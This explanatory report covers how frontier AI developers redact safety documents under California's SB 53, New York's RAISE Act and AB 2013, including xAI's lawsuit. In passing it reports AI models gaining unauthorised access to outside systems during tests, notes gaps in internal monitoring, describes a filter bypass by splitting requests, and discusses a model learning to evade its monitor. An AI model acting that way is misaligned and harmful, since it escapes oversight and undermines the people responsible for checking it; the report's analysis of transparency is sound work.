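# Redacting AI safety documentation: what developers may withhold from the public, regulators and outside evaluators, and what they must keep

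## What is redacted from AI safety documents, and who reads which version?

Redaction is the removal of specific material from a document before it goes to a particular reader, while the full version is kept elsewhere. Frontier developers, the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models, redact the documents in which they assess whether those models could contribute to a catastrophe such as a biological attack. California law sets the threshold for these models at more than 10^26 computing operations used in training. Outsiders need the details in these documents to judge whether the developer's conclusions are sound, but some of those details would help a competitor copy a method or an attacker find a weak point. A developer may therefore produce several versions of one document, and what readers can check depends on which version they receive.

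Much of what outsiders know about redaction comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has published redacted risk assessments since 2025. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article on the company's August 2026 report, The Next Web wrote that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The evidence is lopsided because a developer that publishes no risk assessment has no redactions to explain.

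### The documents

A safety framework sets out how a developer will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) counted twelve developers that had published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Since January 1, 2026, section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code has required the larger frontier developers to publish their frameworks and review them at least once a year. Within 30 days of a material change, they must publish the new text with a justification.

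Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe the model's capabilities and test results. California requires a "transparency report" at the same time, and a developer can use a system card to meet that requirement. The larger developers must include their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, but only as summaries.

In a risk report, the developer argues for a conclusion. Anthropic wrote that its February 2026 *Risk Report* went beyond its system cards by covering safeguards as well as models, including models that only staff used, and by giving an overall verdict on each category of risk. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) chose the term "risk report" over "safety case" because "safety case" might imply that the company had shown the risk to be below some fixed level, when they were only describing the level they saw.

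Few outsiders see the records behind these documents. Test records are the prompts, transcripts and scores that staff use to write a system card. Training-data documentation describes the data that went into a model, where the developer got it and what the developer filtered out.

Published incident reports can omit incidents that only the underlying records reveal. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them through an automated search of roughly 141,000 transcripts, but later reported that the search had missed a batch. Staff discovered that batch in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in it, from January.

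### The readers

The public reads whatever the developer posts. Its readers include researchers and customers who want to know whether to believe the developer's safety conclusions, as well as competitors and attackers. The developer cannot bind them to secrecy, so the public version is usually the most heavily redacted.

Government bodies read these documents to decide whether to act. California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its own models, every three months by default. In the European Union, developers that have signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI give the AI Office a document on each model's risks, called the Model Report. After an incident, officials tend to want much more than a summary. Rep. Casar's office, in the US House of Representatives, sent Anthropic a follow-up letter asking which period, models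 and types of test its 141,006 reviewed runs covered. The office also requested the task prompts and asked what the models' reasoning traces showed and whether anyone had warned the company beforehand.

External reviewers are outside organisations that a developer invites to judge whether the evidence supports its argument. They need the unredacted text and someone to answer questions about it. Because they work by invitation, the developer can decline to invite a critical reviewer back. Auditors, by contrast, are outside organisations that a law requires the developer to engage. They typically check whether the developer did what it promised in its framework, so they need the records behind the argument more than the argument itself.

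### What leaves a mark

The contents page of Anthropic's February report lists section 7.7 as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers know that an appendix exists and where it sits, and can ask for it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 4.6, counted five redactions in the public text, each with a footnote. California likewise requires developers to describe and justify their redactions, as far as the reason for redacting permits, and to keep the unredacted version for five years.

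Some redaction marks don't show which claims the missing text qualifies. Anthropic's August 2026 report lists ten security controls that protect its model weights, the files that make up a trained model. According to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog commentary, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Readers can't fully rely on any single item in the list because it may be one of those six.

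Readers cannot see from a document that something has been omitted. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. The Next Web reported that roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges on those platforms. Anthropic published its February risk report during this period and later acknowledged that it had not considered the platforms as a risk surface. The omission seems to have been unintentional, but it left readers in February as uninformed as deliberate concealment would have. In August the company revised its February verdict on the risk from "very low" to "low".

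Text can also disappear between versions. Zhu traced commitments across successive editions of safety frameworks and found that developers' own accounts of their revisions did not identify 64% of material changes by a strict standard, or 30% by a lenient one. Changes that weakened a commitment went unannounced more often than changes that strengthened one (70% against 52%). The exact figures deserve some caution because an AI system did the first pass of coding and no second person coded the changes independently. A simple remedy is a redline, a marked-up comparison of the two versions that shows every deletion.

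Replacing details with a summary is harder to spot because the summary is still true. Anthropic wrote in its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 that it had scanned its training environments for any that might reward a model for seeking power, and that the scan had failed on "a small minority" of them. METR learned in private correspondence that the figure was 4%, and that staff had done a basic check of the unscanned environments. METR thought the failures added some uncertainty and the check removed much of it, but someone with only the public report could not make either adjustment.

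Substitution replaces the original with something else, such as synthetic records, aggregate statistics or a disguised account of an event. Unless the developer labels the replacement, a reader may take it for the real thing. When Anthropic redacted one incident in full from its August report, a labelled, abstracted account would have told the public more than the redaction did. Anthropic then published a critique of the draft that it had asked its own model, Mythos 5, to write. According to The Next Web, the critique included the objection that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version of the incident.

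### Trade secrets

Developers usually say they redact text because it would increase the risk of misuse, or because it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify doing so. Anthropic (2025) gave these two reasons in its pilot report and has repeated them nearly word for word since.

The commercial reason for redaction often rests on trade secrecy, which has a legal definition. The Ninth Circuit's jury instruction *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined* sets out three requirements under the federal statute. The information must be secret, meaning that others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have independent economic value, actual or potential, because it is secret. The California Civil Code has much the same test.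 The amount of computation behind a model could qualify if knowing it would change rivals' plans and they can't work it out from public facts. Commercial sensitivity is a looser idea. METR noted that one passage Anthropic had cut as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property.

The law requires reasonable efforts to maintain secrecy, so a developer can still tell some people. If it shows a method to a reviewer under a confidentiality agreement, it has kept control of the method. If the reviewer leaks it, section 3426.1 of the California Civil Code counts the breach of a duty to maintain secrecy among the "improper means" on which the owner can base a claim. Publication is different because readers owe no such duty, and once the information is generally known, it no longer meets the first element of the definition. A California court held in *Sinclair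 v. Aquarius Electronics* (1974), as quoted by the law firm site California Business Lawyer & Corporate Lawyer, that a trade secret is by definition something "which has not been placed in the public domain."

Trade secrecy is therefore a much better reason to keep a passage from the public than from a reader who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Even confidential disclosure can weaken a trade secret claim, however. Sierra IP Law's *Trade Secret Fundamentals* advises businesses that a court is more likely to find their efforts to protect a secret reasonable when fewer people know it.

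### Findings that help an attacker

A good write-up of how a safeguard fails may also show readers how to defeat it. Anthropic's August report covers the system that monitors how its models behave inside the company. The public version gives the share of traffic that the monitors sample, which ranges from 0.02% to 100%, and says that there are simple ways to disable monitoring. As ai.rud.is noted, Anthropic described the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. Any security team would be familiar with the concern about search indexes. The concern about training data is newer, since a future model trained on the published report might learn the weaknesses of its own monitoring.

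Anthropic thus published the size of the gap in its monitoring and withheld how to exploit it. That is a sensible place to draw the line, but the size is also useful to an attacker. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all took place on traffic that it sampled at 0.2%. Knowing which traffic that is would help someone work out why the monitors caught so little, but any version of the number that helps them would also help someone planning to misuse a model.

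A developer can disclose a vulnerability after fixing it, because the description is then much less useful to an attacker. Anthropic disclosed in August that, before April 2026, a hostile person could probably have gained access to models without the biological filters by getting a job at one of its data vendors. It could disclose this because the filters were running by then.

### One passage, four readers

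Suppose a developer writes this in a risk report on an invented system, Model K:

> We trained Model K with 4 × 10^26 operations. Before training, we removed hazardous biology papers with a classifier that drops any document scoring above 0.3 on a list of 1,200 laboratory techniques. In testing, the filter that blocks questions about pathogens let through 9 of 200 harmful requests, and all 9 were among the 10 requests that our testers had split across two conversations. We conclude that Model K adds little to the risk of a biological attack.

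The public might receive a redacted version:

> We trained Model K with [redacted: trade secret]. Before training, we removed hazardous biology papers [method redacted: trade secret]. In testing, the filter that blocks questions about pathogens let through [redacted: public safety]. We conclude that Model K adds little to the risk of a biological attack.

Readers can see three redactions and a reason for each, but they can't tell whether Model K is four times over California's threshold or forty, whether the data filter was strict, or whether the safeguard failed often. The redactions leave only the conclusion intact and remove everything that might count against it.

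A government body might get a summary in which the developer reports that Model K exceeds 10^26 operations, that it filtered the training data for hazardous biology, that the safeguard blocked more than 95% of harmful requests, and that the added risk is small. All of this matches the original, but the summary leaves out the most important fact in the passage without marking the cut. A person who splits a request across two conversations gets past the safeguard nine times in ten, and an attacker who discovers this will do it every time. California forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Whether this summary would break that rule is debatable, and an official who doesn't know about the omission has no reason to raise the question.

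An external reviewer might read all four sentences under a confidentiality agreement. She can see the nine-in-ten figure and dispute the conclusion, but without the transcripts she can't check whether the testers counted correctly or tried other tricks. Her published review can report that a redacted passage weakens the developer's case, but probably not how, so the public has to trust her judgement.

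An auditor might receive the uncut passage and 20 of the 200 transcripts, drawn at random. He can compare the text with the records, which the other three cannot. But a random draw would miss all nine failures about 38% of the time, and he could then neither confirm nor correct the third sentence. If the developer chose the 20 transcripts, he could not calculate the chance of missing them all.

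## On what grounds may a developer redact a document it publishes?

In the redacted passage about Model K, the invented developer gave "trade secret" and "public safety" as its reasons. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, allows both grounds and three others. The bill became law on September 29, 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, and developers have had to publish under it since January 1, 2026. New York enacted a different list of grounds in December 2025 and replaced it three months later with California's wording. The two states will have almost the same rule once New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

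### The documents California's clause covers

The redaction clause is subdivision (f) of section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code. It applies when a frontier developer "publishes documents to comply with this section", which means its safety framework and its transparency reports. If a developer voluntarily publishes some other risk assessment, the clause neither limits its reasons for redacting nor requires it to explain the cuts.

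The section doesn't make clear whether the clause covers a whole system card or only the required information, which may be a small part of the card. The clause covers "documents" that a developer publishes to comply, which suggests that it covers the whole card. But a developer could argue that it publishes only the required information "to comply", and that it may cut the rest as it pleases.

Lawmakers removed assessments of internally used models from SB 53's public disclosure requirements, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis that staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote shortly before the final votes. Developers instead send the state confidential summaries of those assessments.

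### The five grounds

A redaction must be necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or "to comply with any federal or state law".

A developer can cite trade secrets or cybersecurity as grounds for redaction only if they are its own. If its framework described a data vendor's secret method or a weakness in a cloud provider's network, the developer would need another ground for redacting the description, such as a law that forbids it to reveal the vendor's secret, or a danger to the public from the weakness. A confidentiality clause in its contract with the vendor isn't itself a federal or state law, but breaking the contract might also break trade secret law.

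Public safety is the broadest ground, because it doesn't depend on whose system or secret is at stake. It is the natural ground for redacting a method of getting past a biological filter. The national security ground covers only the United States, so a British agency's request for secrecy would not be enough by itself. A developer also could not rely on a European confidentiality rule, because the legal compliance ground covers only federal and state law.

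Legal compliance is the easiest ground to accept when the developer has no choice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company publishes to meet SB 53, explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. If a developer tested a model in such a setting and the results were classified, it could hardly publish them.

SB 53 does not list commercial sensitivity as a ground for redaction, although it is one of Anthropic's two usual reasons for redacting its risk reports. The other, the risk of misuse, falls under public safety. Commercial sensitivity is broader than trade secrecy and can cover a passage that contains no intellectual property, as METR noted about one of Anthropic's redactions. To redact such a passage from a document covered by SB 53, Anthropic would have to show that the passage was a trade secret or find another ground.

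The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, also described the exception more loosely than the statute does. He said in a statement printed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that developers would publish their frameworks "in redacted form to protect intellectual property". Intellectual property also includes patents and copyrights, which don't depend on keeping the text secret and aren't grounds for redaction under the clause.

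### What "necessary" rules out

Section 22757.12 does not define "necessary". In ordinary use, a redaction isn't necessary if a smaller one would protect the same interest equally well. Model K's developer redacted its whole computing figure as a trade secret. Yet California requires a transparency report only for models above 10^26 operations, so anyone reading Model K's report already knows the model is above that threshold. The developer could publish "more than 10^26" and redact only the exact number.

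The same reasoning applies to its data filter. A competitor might learn something from the cut-off of 0.3 or the list of 1,200 laboratory techniques. It would learn much less from the fact that the developer used a classifier, which is a standard tool. Disclosing that would at least tell readers what kind of filter it was.

Under the clause, a developer's right to redact depends on the circumstances when it publishes the document. A passage on a security weakness may be dangerous then and harmless six months later, after the developer has fixed the weakness. The clause does not require the developer to restore the passage.

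### The duty to explain

A developer that publishes a redacted document must state in it the "character and justification of the redaction". The character is presumably the kind of material removed, such as a test result or a description of a security control. The justification is the ground for the redaction and the reason that ground applies. A label such as "[redacted: trade secret]" is therefore incomplete, because it gives a ground without describing the material. The singular "the redaction" suggests that each redaction needs its own explanation, rather than a general notice on the first page.

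This duty applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". Some limit is unavoidable. If a developer explained that a redacted passage described how to use an ordinary staff laptop to switch off the developer's monitoring, it would reveal much of the method.

But the limit is also easy to exploit. A developer could label every cut "security-sensitive material" and claim that any further detail would help attackers. It could also claim that the existence of a passage was sensitive and leave the cut unmarked. The clause doesn't plainly forbid this, because it doesn't expressly require a mark where text is missing. Claiming that a passage's existence is sensitive would usually be hard to defend, since an attacker gains very little from learning that a security section has a gap.

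### How the ban on misleading statements limits a cut

Subdivision (e) of the same section prohibits "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from a developer's frontier models, or about how the developer manages that risk. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban covers statements outside the documents the law requires, such as those in a voluntary risk report or an interview, so it applies to cuts that the redaction clause doesn't cover.

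A developer can break this rule by keeping a claim and cutting the fact that qualifies it. Model K's developer has a good public safety reason to hide the trick of splitting a request across two conversations. But if it removes only the trick, which is the smallest cut that protects the public, readers will still learn that the filter let through 9 of 200 harmful requests, or 4.5%. That figure is correct but misleading, because an attacker who knows the trick would succeed about 90% of the time.

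The developer can solve the problem by using its explanation to carry the missing fact:

> We trained Model K with more than 10^26 operations [exact figure redacted: trade secret]. Before training, we removed hazardous biology papers with a classifier [cut-off and list of techniques redacted: trade secret]. In testing, the filter that blocks questions about pathogens let through 9 of 200 harmful requests. All 9 used the same technique, which worked in 9 of 10 attempts [description of the technique redacted: public safety]. We conclude that Model K adds little to the risk of a biological attack.

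Nobody could reproduce the attack from this version, although an attacker would learn that a reliable one exists. Readers can now also see a strong reason to doubt the last sentence. The earlier version removed the whole test result, which hid that reason and protected the public only slightly better.

If a developer justifies redacting an embarrassing test result by calling it a trade secret when it has no commercial value, that justification might itself count as a false statement about how the developer manages risk.

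The ban has an exception for a statement that was made "in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A statement must meet both conditions, so a developer that sincerely holds an unreasonable view of its own safeguards isn't protected. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, this exception was one of the changes that narrowed the bill in response to opponents.

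### New York's two versions

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, after agreeing with legislators to amend it. In an accompanying memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

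The 2025 text, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required a developer to publish its "safety and security protocol" with "appropriate redactions", defined as those the developer "may make when necessary to" serve one of five purposes. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), bill S8828, omits the phrase "appropriate redactions". Its section 1421(5) follows California's clause with only trivial changes, such as "such frontier developer's trade secrets" for "the frontier developer's trade secrets".

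| | RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that a developer may redact | The safety and security protocol | Safety frameworks and transparency reports |
| Trade secrets | A ground, with a definition in the act | A ground, with no definition in the act |
| Public safety | A ground, "to the extent the developer can reasonably predict such risks" | A ground, without that limit |
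| Developer's cybersecurity | Not listed | A ground |
| US national security | Not listed | A ground |
| Employee or customer privacy | A ground | Not listed |
| Other laws | A ground for confidential or "otherwise controlled" information | A ground for compliance with any federal or state law |
| Public explanation of a redaction | Not required | Character and justification, as far as the ground allows |
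| Misleading omissions | Prohibited if the developer acts knowingly | Not mentioned |

Readers benefit most from the duty to explain redactions. Under the 2025 text, a developer could have published a heavily redacted protocol without explaining why. The public would have relied mainly on state officials for protection, because they could have asked for a copy with very few redactions. The amended act requires a public explanation but gives officials no equivalent right to see the text.

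The new grounds probably change less than they seem to. Under the 2025 text, a developer could often have justified redacting its security arrangements by calling them trade secrets, or by arguing that the theft of a dangerous model would threaten public safety. Now that cybersecurity is a separate ground, the developer can cite it directly.

Privacy, by contrast, is no longer a ground for redaction in itself. To redact an employee's name from a published document, a developer must now cite a law that protects the name or a danger, such as an attacker targeting that person. It will seldom need to redact a name, because it can write "a member of the security team" instead.

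It is hard to say which of the two bans on misleading readers is stricter. The 2025 version covered "false or materially misleading statements or omissions", but only those made knowingly. The final version, again copied from California, doesn't mention omissions or require knowledge. A developer that left out a known safeguard failure, without saying anything the failure would contradict, would have faced more legal risk under the older text. The newer text is riskier for a developer that carelessly published a false claim about its safeguards, since carelessness is hard to call reasonable.

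The redaction right in section 1421(5) covers every document that a developer publishes to comply with the section, including the framework. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), an early client alert from the law firm Wiley, describes it more narrowly, as a right to redact the transparency report.

The 2025 act was due to take effect on March 19, 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law. Eight days later, Hochul signed the amendment that moved the effective date to 2027, so "appropriate redactions" seems to have been the legal standard in New York for about a week. The state's current online code, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), contains only the new article and marks it as effective on January 1, 2027.

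### What developers have published

Developers began publishing frameworks for SB 53 before it took effect. Anthropic was the first major company to do so, on December 19, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). xAI (2025), which makes the Grok models, followed with a framework, last updated on December 30, that it said complied with the act. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28.

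Anthropic and OpenAI each now have two sets of rules, one for legal compliance and one that is voluntary. Anthropic describes its Frontier Compliance Framework as the document it uses to comply with SB 53, and its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that may go beyond the law. OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework for practices that exceed its legal obligations. The redaction clause clearly applies to the compliance documents, but it applies to the voluntary ones only if the developer also uses them to comply.

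This split makes it harder to tell how developers use the clause. The best-documented redactions are in Anthropic's risk reports, but those reports seem to fall under the voluntary part of the company's system. If so, they show how a company redacts when it sets its own terms, and Anthropic marks and footnotes its redactions as a matter of its own policy.

OpenAI's document is direct evidence of practice under SB 53. Its sections on risk tiers, safety mitigations and incident response have no redaction marks, and need none, because OpenAI wrote them in general terms. The cybersecurity section, for example, refers to "measurable thresholds" but describes its three tiers in words. A model reaches the middle tier if it can, among other things, automate whole cyber operations "against reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI says it compares test results with performance levels fixed in advance,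 but the section doesn't give those levels. The document also names an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and outlines the stages of a response, but doesn't reproduce the plan.

OpenAI publishes this document both as its frontier AI framework under California law and as the "publicly available summary" of its Safety and Security Framework under the European Union's Code of Practice. The word "summary" implies that a fuller text exists, so European readers can infer that the public version leaves things out. Under California law, the same document is the complete framework, so OpenAI has no redactions to explain and no unredacted version that the clause would require it to keep.

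General wording appears to be lawful. A California framework has to describe how a developer "approaches" ten subjects, and the transparency report needs to include only "summaries" of the risk assessments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". General wording also helps a large developer legally, because it must comply with its own framework. A promise to use "appropriate" safeguards is easier to keep than a promise to block 99% of harmful requests.

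OpenAI's framework is one example of how a developer can satisfy the law's publication duty without using the redaction clause. Other companies may be more specific or more open about what they cut.

A developer can also remove detail by issuing a new version of its framework. xAI (2026) put a new version into effect on June 30, six months after the first. A developer that drops a commitment from a new version has modified the framework, so the redaction clause probably doesn't apply. California separately requires developers to justify material changes, but this helps only if the justification mentions the dropped commitment. Zhu found that developers' accounts of earlier revisions often left such changes out.

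### Is the developer judge in its own cause?

Critics can object that the developer chooses what to cut, decides whether the cut is necessary, writes the explanation and holds the only complete copy, while also having the most to gain from hiding a bad result. Neither state requires a developer to get approval before it publishes a redacted document. An early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped that requirement before the bill passed.

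The developer decides first what to redact, but its decision isn't legally final. The clause allows redactions "that are necessary", not those the developer believes are necessary, so a court could find that a developer had cut too much even if it acted honestly. The written explanation commits the developer to a reason when it publishes, and an investigator can later test that reason against the unredacted text, which the developer must keep for five years. A developer that invented a reason would also risk breaking the ban on false statements. Companies make many other legal judgements about themselves, such as what to disclose to investors, and regulators intervene afterwards.

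That reply works reasonably well for a redaction that readers can see. Readers and journalists can question a weak explanation, and an attorney general can use it to start an inquiry. The reply works less well when the explanation is vague, because an official would need some other reason to suspect that the missing text was important. Model K's original redactions all cited a lawful ground, but an official could not have learned from the published passage that the safeguard failed nine times in ten against one trick.

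The reply fails almost completely for material that the developer never put in the document. The clause puts its heaviest burden on a developer that marks its redactions and so shows readers where the gaps are. Each marked redaction must be necessary, and the developer must explain it and keep the original. If the developer leaves the same fact out of its first draft, it only has to avoid making a misleading statement, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise leaving it out.

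New York's law may reduce this advantage. It requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten subjects, while California's law requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. New York State Senate bill S8828 also authorises a new office in the Department of Financial Services to write rules for the act and consider further publication requirements. The office could, for example, require every framework to include test thresholds or failure rates. A developer could then withhold them only by redacting them and giving a reason.

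## When does a claim of trade secrecy, security risk or national security justify a redaction?

A developer can cite a lawful ground for redacting almost any passage it wants to withhold. Whether that ground justifies the redaction depends on what the passage contains and what a reader could do with it. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act explains how to judge this. For trade secrets, the most useful guidance so far comes from a lawsuit over a different California law, which requires developers to describe their training data.

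### What xAI says California would take

Since January 1, 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has required developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the law covers systems released to Californians since January 1, 2022, including free ones, and has no minimum company size. The summary must address twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (for which developers may give general ranges), whether and why the developer cleaned the data, and whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted material.

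AB 2013 exempts a few systems entirely, such as those that serve only to operate aircraft, but has no redaction clause for the rest. SB 53 lets developers cut secrets from the document it requires, whereas AB 2013 is meant to avoid exposing secrets by requiring little detail. A developer worried about revealing a secret under AB 2013 therefore has to write more vaguely.

xAI sued California's attorney general on December 29, 2025. The next day it published a brief disclosure that, by its own account, revealed no trade secrets. It feared that California would demand more. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company asked the court to stop enforcement while the case continued. It claimed trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes, and its methods of cleaning them.

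xAI's most persuasive argument is about data sources. It said that many developers collect legal texts from court websites, but some might use less obvious sources, such as the legal site Justia, and train a better model as a result. If rivals learned about such a source, they would immediately get the same data. Even a mixture of public sources can be a trade secret if the combination is new.

xAI's argument about the size of its training data is weaker. It said that rivals who knew how much data it used could work out what they lacked. But a total doesn't show which data a rival is missing, and a range shows even less.

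xAI also made a useful concession. It objected to questions such as whether its data includes personal information only "to the extent" that they demand more than a "yes" or "no". On xAI's own account, then, a one-word answer about a dataset needn't give away a secret. That matters for safety documents, because a reader who wants to know whether a developer removed hazardous biology papers can learn a lot from a yes or a no.

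### The takings claim

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property. xAI argued first that a trade secret consists of the right to keep others out, so a law that forces publication takes the whole property at once. Its second argument relied on a balancing test, in which courts consider the owner's reasonable expectations, the economic damage and the character of the government's action. xAI said it began building its datasets in early 2023, before legislators introduced the bill, and that publication would mainly benefit its competitors.

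Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on March 4, 2026. He accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, according to an extract in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), but found xAI's pleading too abstract. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he reasoned that xAI had acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, but had not alleged that its own were unique or unusual in size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Courts in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, require a company to describe its secret precisely enough to distinguish it from general knowledge in the field.

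The same standard would make sense for redactions. A developer that redacts something as a trade secret should be able to tell a judge what the secret is and how it differs from what other developers already do. This needn't expose the secret, since courts can take evidence under seal. xAI itself cited court orders that protect OpenAI's training data during litigation.

Mondaq's *When courts become the regulator* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their AB 2013 disclosures without suing, which makes it harder for xAI to explain why it can't do the same. This is a fair point about general summaries, but it doesn't settle how much detail California may demand. OpenAI's disclosure sorts its data into broad groups, such as public material and data from partners. If California accepts that level of detail, xAI probably has little to lose, but OpenAI's example doesn't show how much harm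 naming sources would do.

Supporters of the law compare it to food labelling, and *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) called it "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label". That comparison carries a risk for California. xAI relied partly on *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law on disclosing tobacco ingredients because it would have destroyed trade secrets. But the Massachusetts law required the ingredients of each brand, which is much closer to a recipe than the high-level summary California requires.

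### The speech claim and the appeal

xAI's First Amendment argument could matter more for safety documents. The company says that California is forcing it to speak, and that courts should apply strict scrutiny, under which few laws survive. Judge Bernal instead treated the disclosures as probable commercial speech, because they inform people who are deciding whether to use a product. He applied an intermediate test, which asks whether a law directly advances a substantial government interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

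xAI had argued that consumers care about how a model performs and can't do much with facts about its training data. In the extracts printed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), the judge replied that it "strains credulity" to suggest no consumer could use the information. But he also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this claim once both sides had produced more evidence. He rejected its complaint that the law was too vague, at least for the time being, noting that xAI used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint.

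xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, whose judges heard the case on November 18, 2026. They seemed sceptical of xAI, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported, and cited recent rulings in which their court had upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. One of them, Judge Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI. The lower court has paused its own proceedings in the meantime, and developers still have to comply with AB 2013.

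The appeal is only about temporary relief, but the judges' reasoning could have much wider effects. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI on speech could threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act, while a ruling on takings or vagueness would probably do less damage elsewhere. The redaction clause is one reason to agree, because a developer that may cut its trade secrets from a safety framework has little basis for claiming that the law requiring the framework took them. The clause is a much weaker defence against the speech argument, because the developer still has to publish the rest.

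California and its supporters want a more lenient test than the one Judge Bernal used. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in which the institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argued for lenient review of laws that require disclosure of accurate facts about commercial products. That argument may apply less well to safety frameworks than to data summaries, because frameworks contain predictions and judgements about catastrophic risk as well as facts.

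### Data, compute and training methods

The dispute over AB 2013 is mostly about consumers, but training data also affects safety. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a guide from a policy group that supports the law, suggests that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of a model for biological or other weapons. The group argues that without disclosure, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has removed that data. A summary would give them only the developer's word, but they could then try to test the claim, and a developer that made it falsely could be in legal trouble.

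Training data can also undermine a model's test results. AI researchers who backed California in court listed "benchmark contamination" among the things undisclosed data can hide, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Contamination means the test questions, or close copies, were in the training data. It can make a model look more capable than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge, or safer than it is on a test of whether it refuses harmful requests. A developer can report that it checked for contamination, and what it found, without listing its data sources.

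The exact amount of computation used in training is a better candidate for redaction. A rival could use the figure to estimate what the model cost and how efficiently the developer trained it. Someone reading for safety mainly wants to know how big a jump the model is from the last one, because a large jump makes earlier tests a worse guide to the new model. The developer could give that reader a range, such as "between three and six times the computation of its predecessor", and reveal much less to the rival.

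Most details of a model's architecture, such as the number and size of its layers, are valuable to rivals but of little use to readers assessing safety. Some details, however, matter for safety. For example, if a developer says it catches misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning, readers need to know whether the model reasons in text that people can read. The developer can state this in a sentence without disclosing the design.

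Redactions of training methods are harder to judge. Suppose a developer uses the same monitor to train a model and to catch its misconduct. The model may learn to avoid setting off the monitor while continuing to misbehave, so the overlap is important, and the developer can disclose it without revealing the details of its training method. But if the developer's main argument is that a new training method makes its model honest, no summary will let the public evaluate that claim. Even if the method is a legitimate trade secret, readers would have to take the central step of the argument on trust.

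### Weak safeguards and embarrassing results

With the cybersecurity and public safety grounds, the reader to worry about is an attacker and not a competitor.

Cryptographers design a cipher to stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, and keep only the key secret. Developers can partly follow this principle by publishing which topics a safeguard covers, whether it checks the model's answers as well as the user's questions, and whether a person reviews the conversations it flags. But a classifier that blocks harmful requests has no key that the developer can change after a leak. Someone who obtained its training examples could build a rough copy and practise getting past it without the developer noticing. Developers can therefore reasonably redact the training examples, but usually not the classifier's existence.

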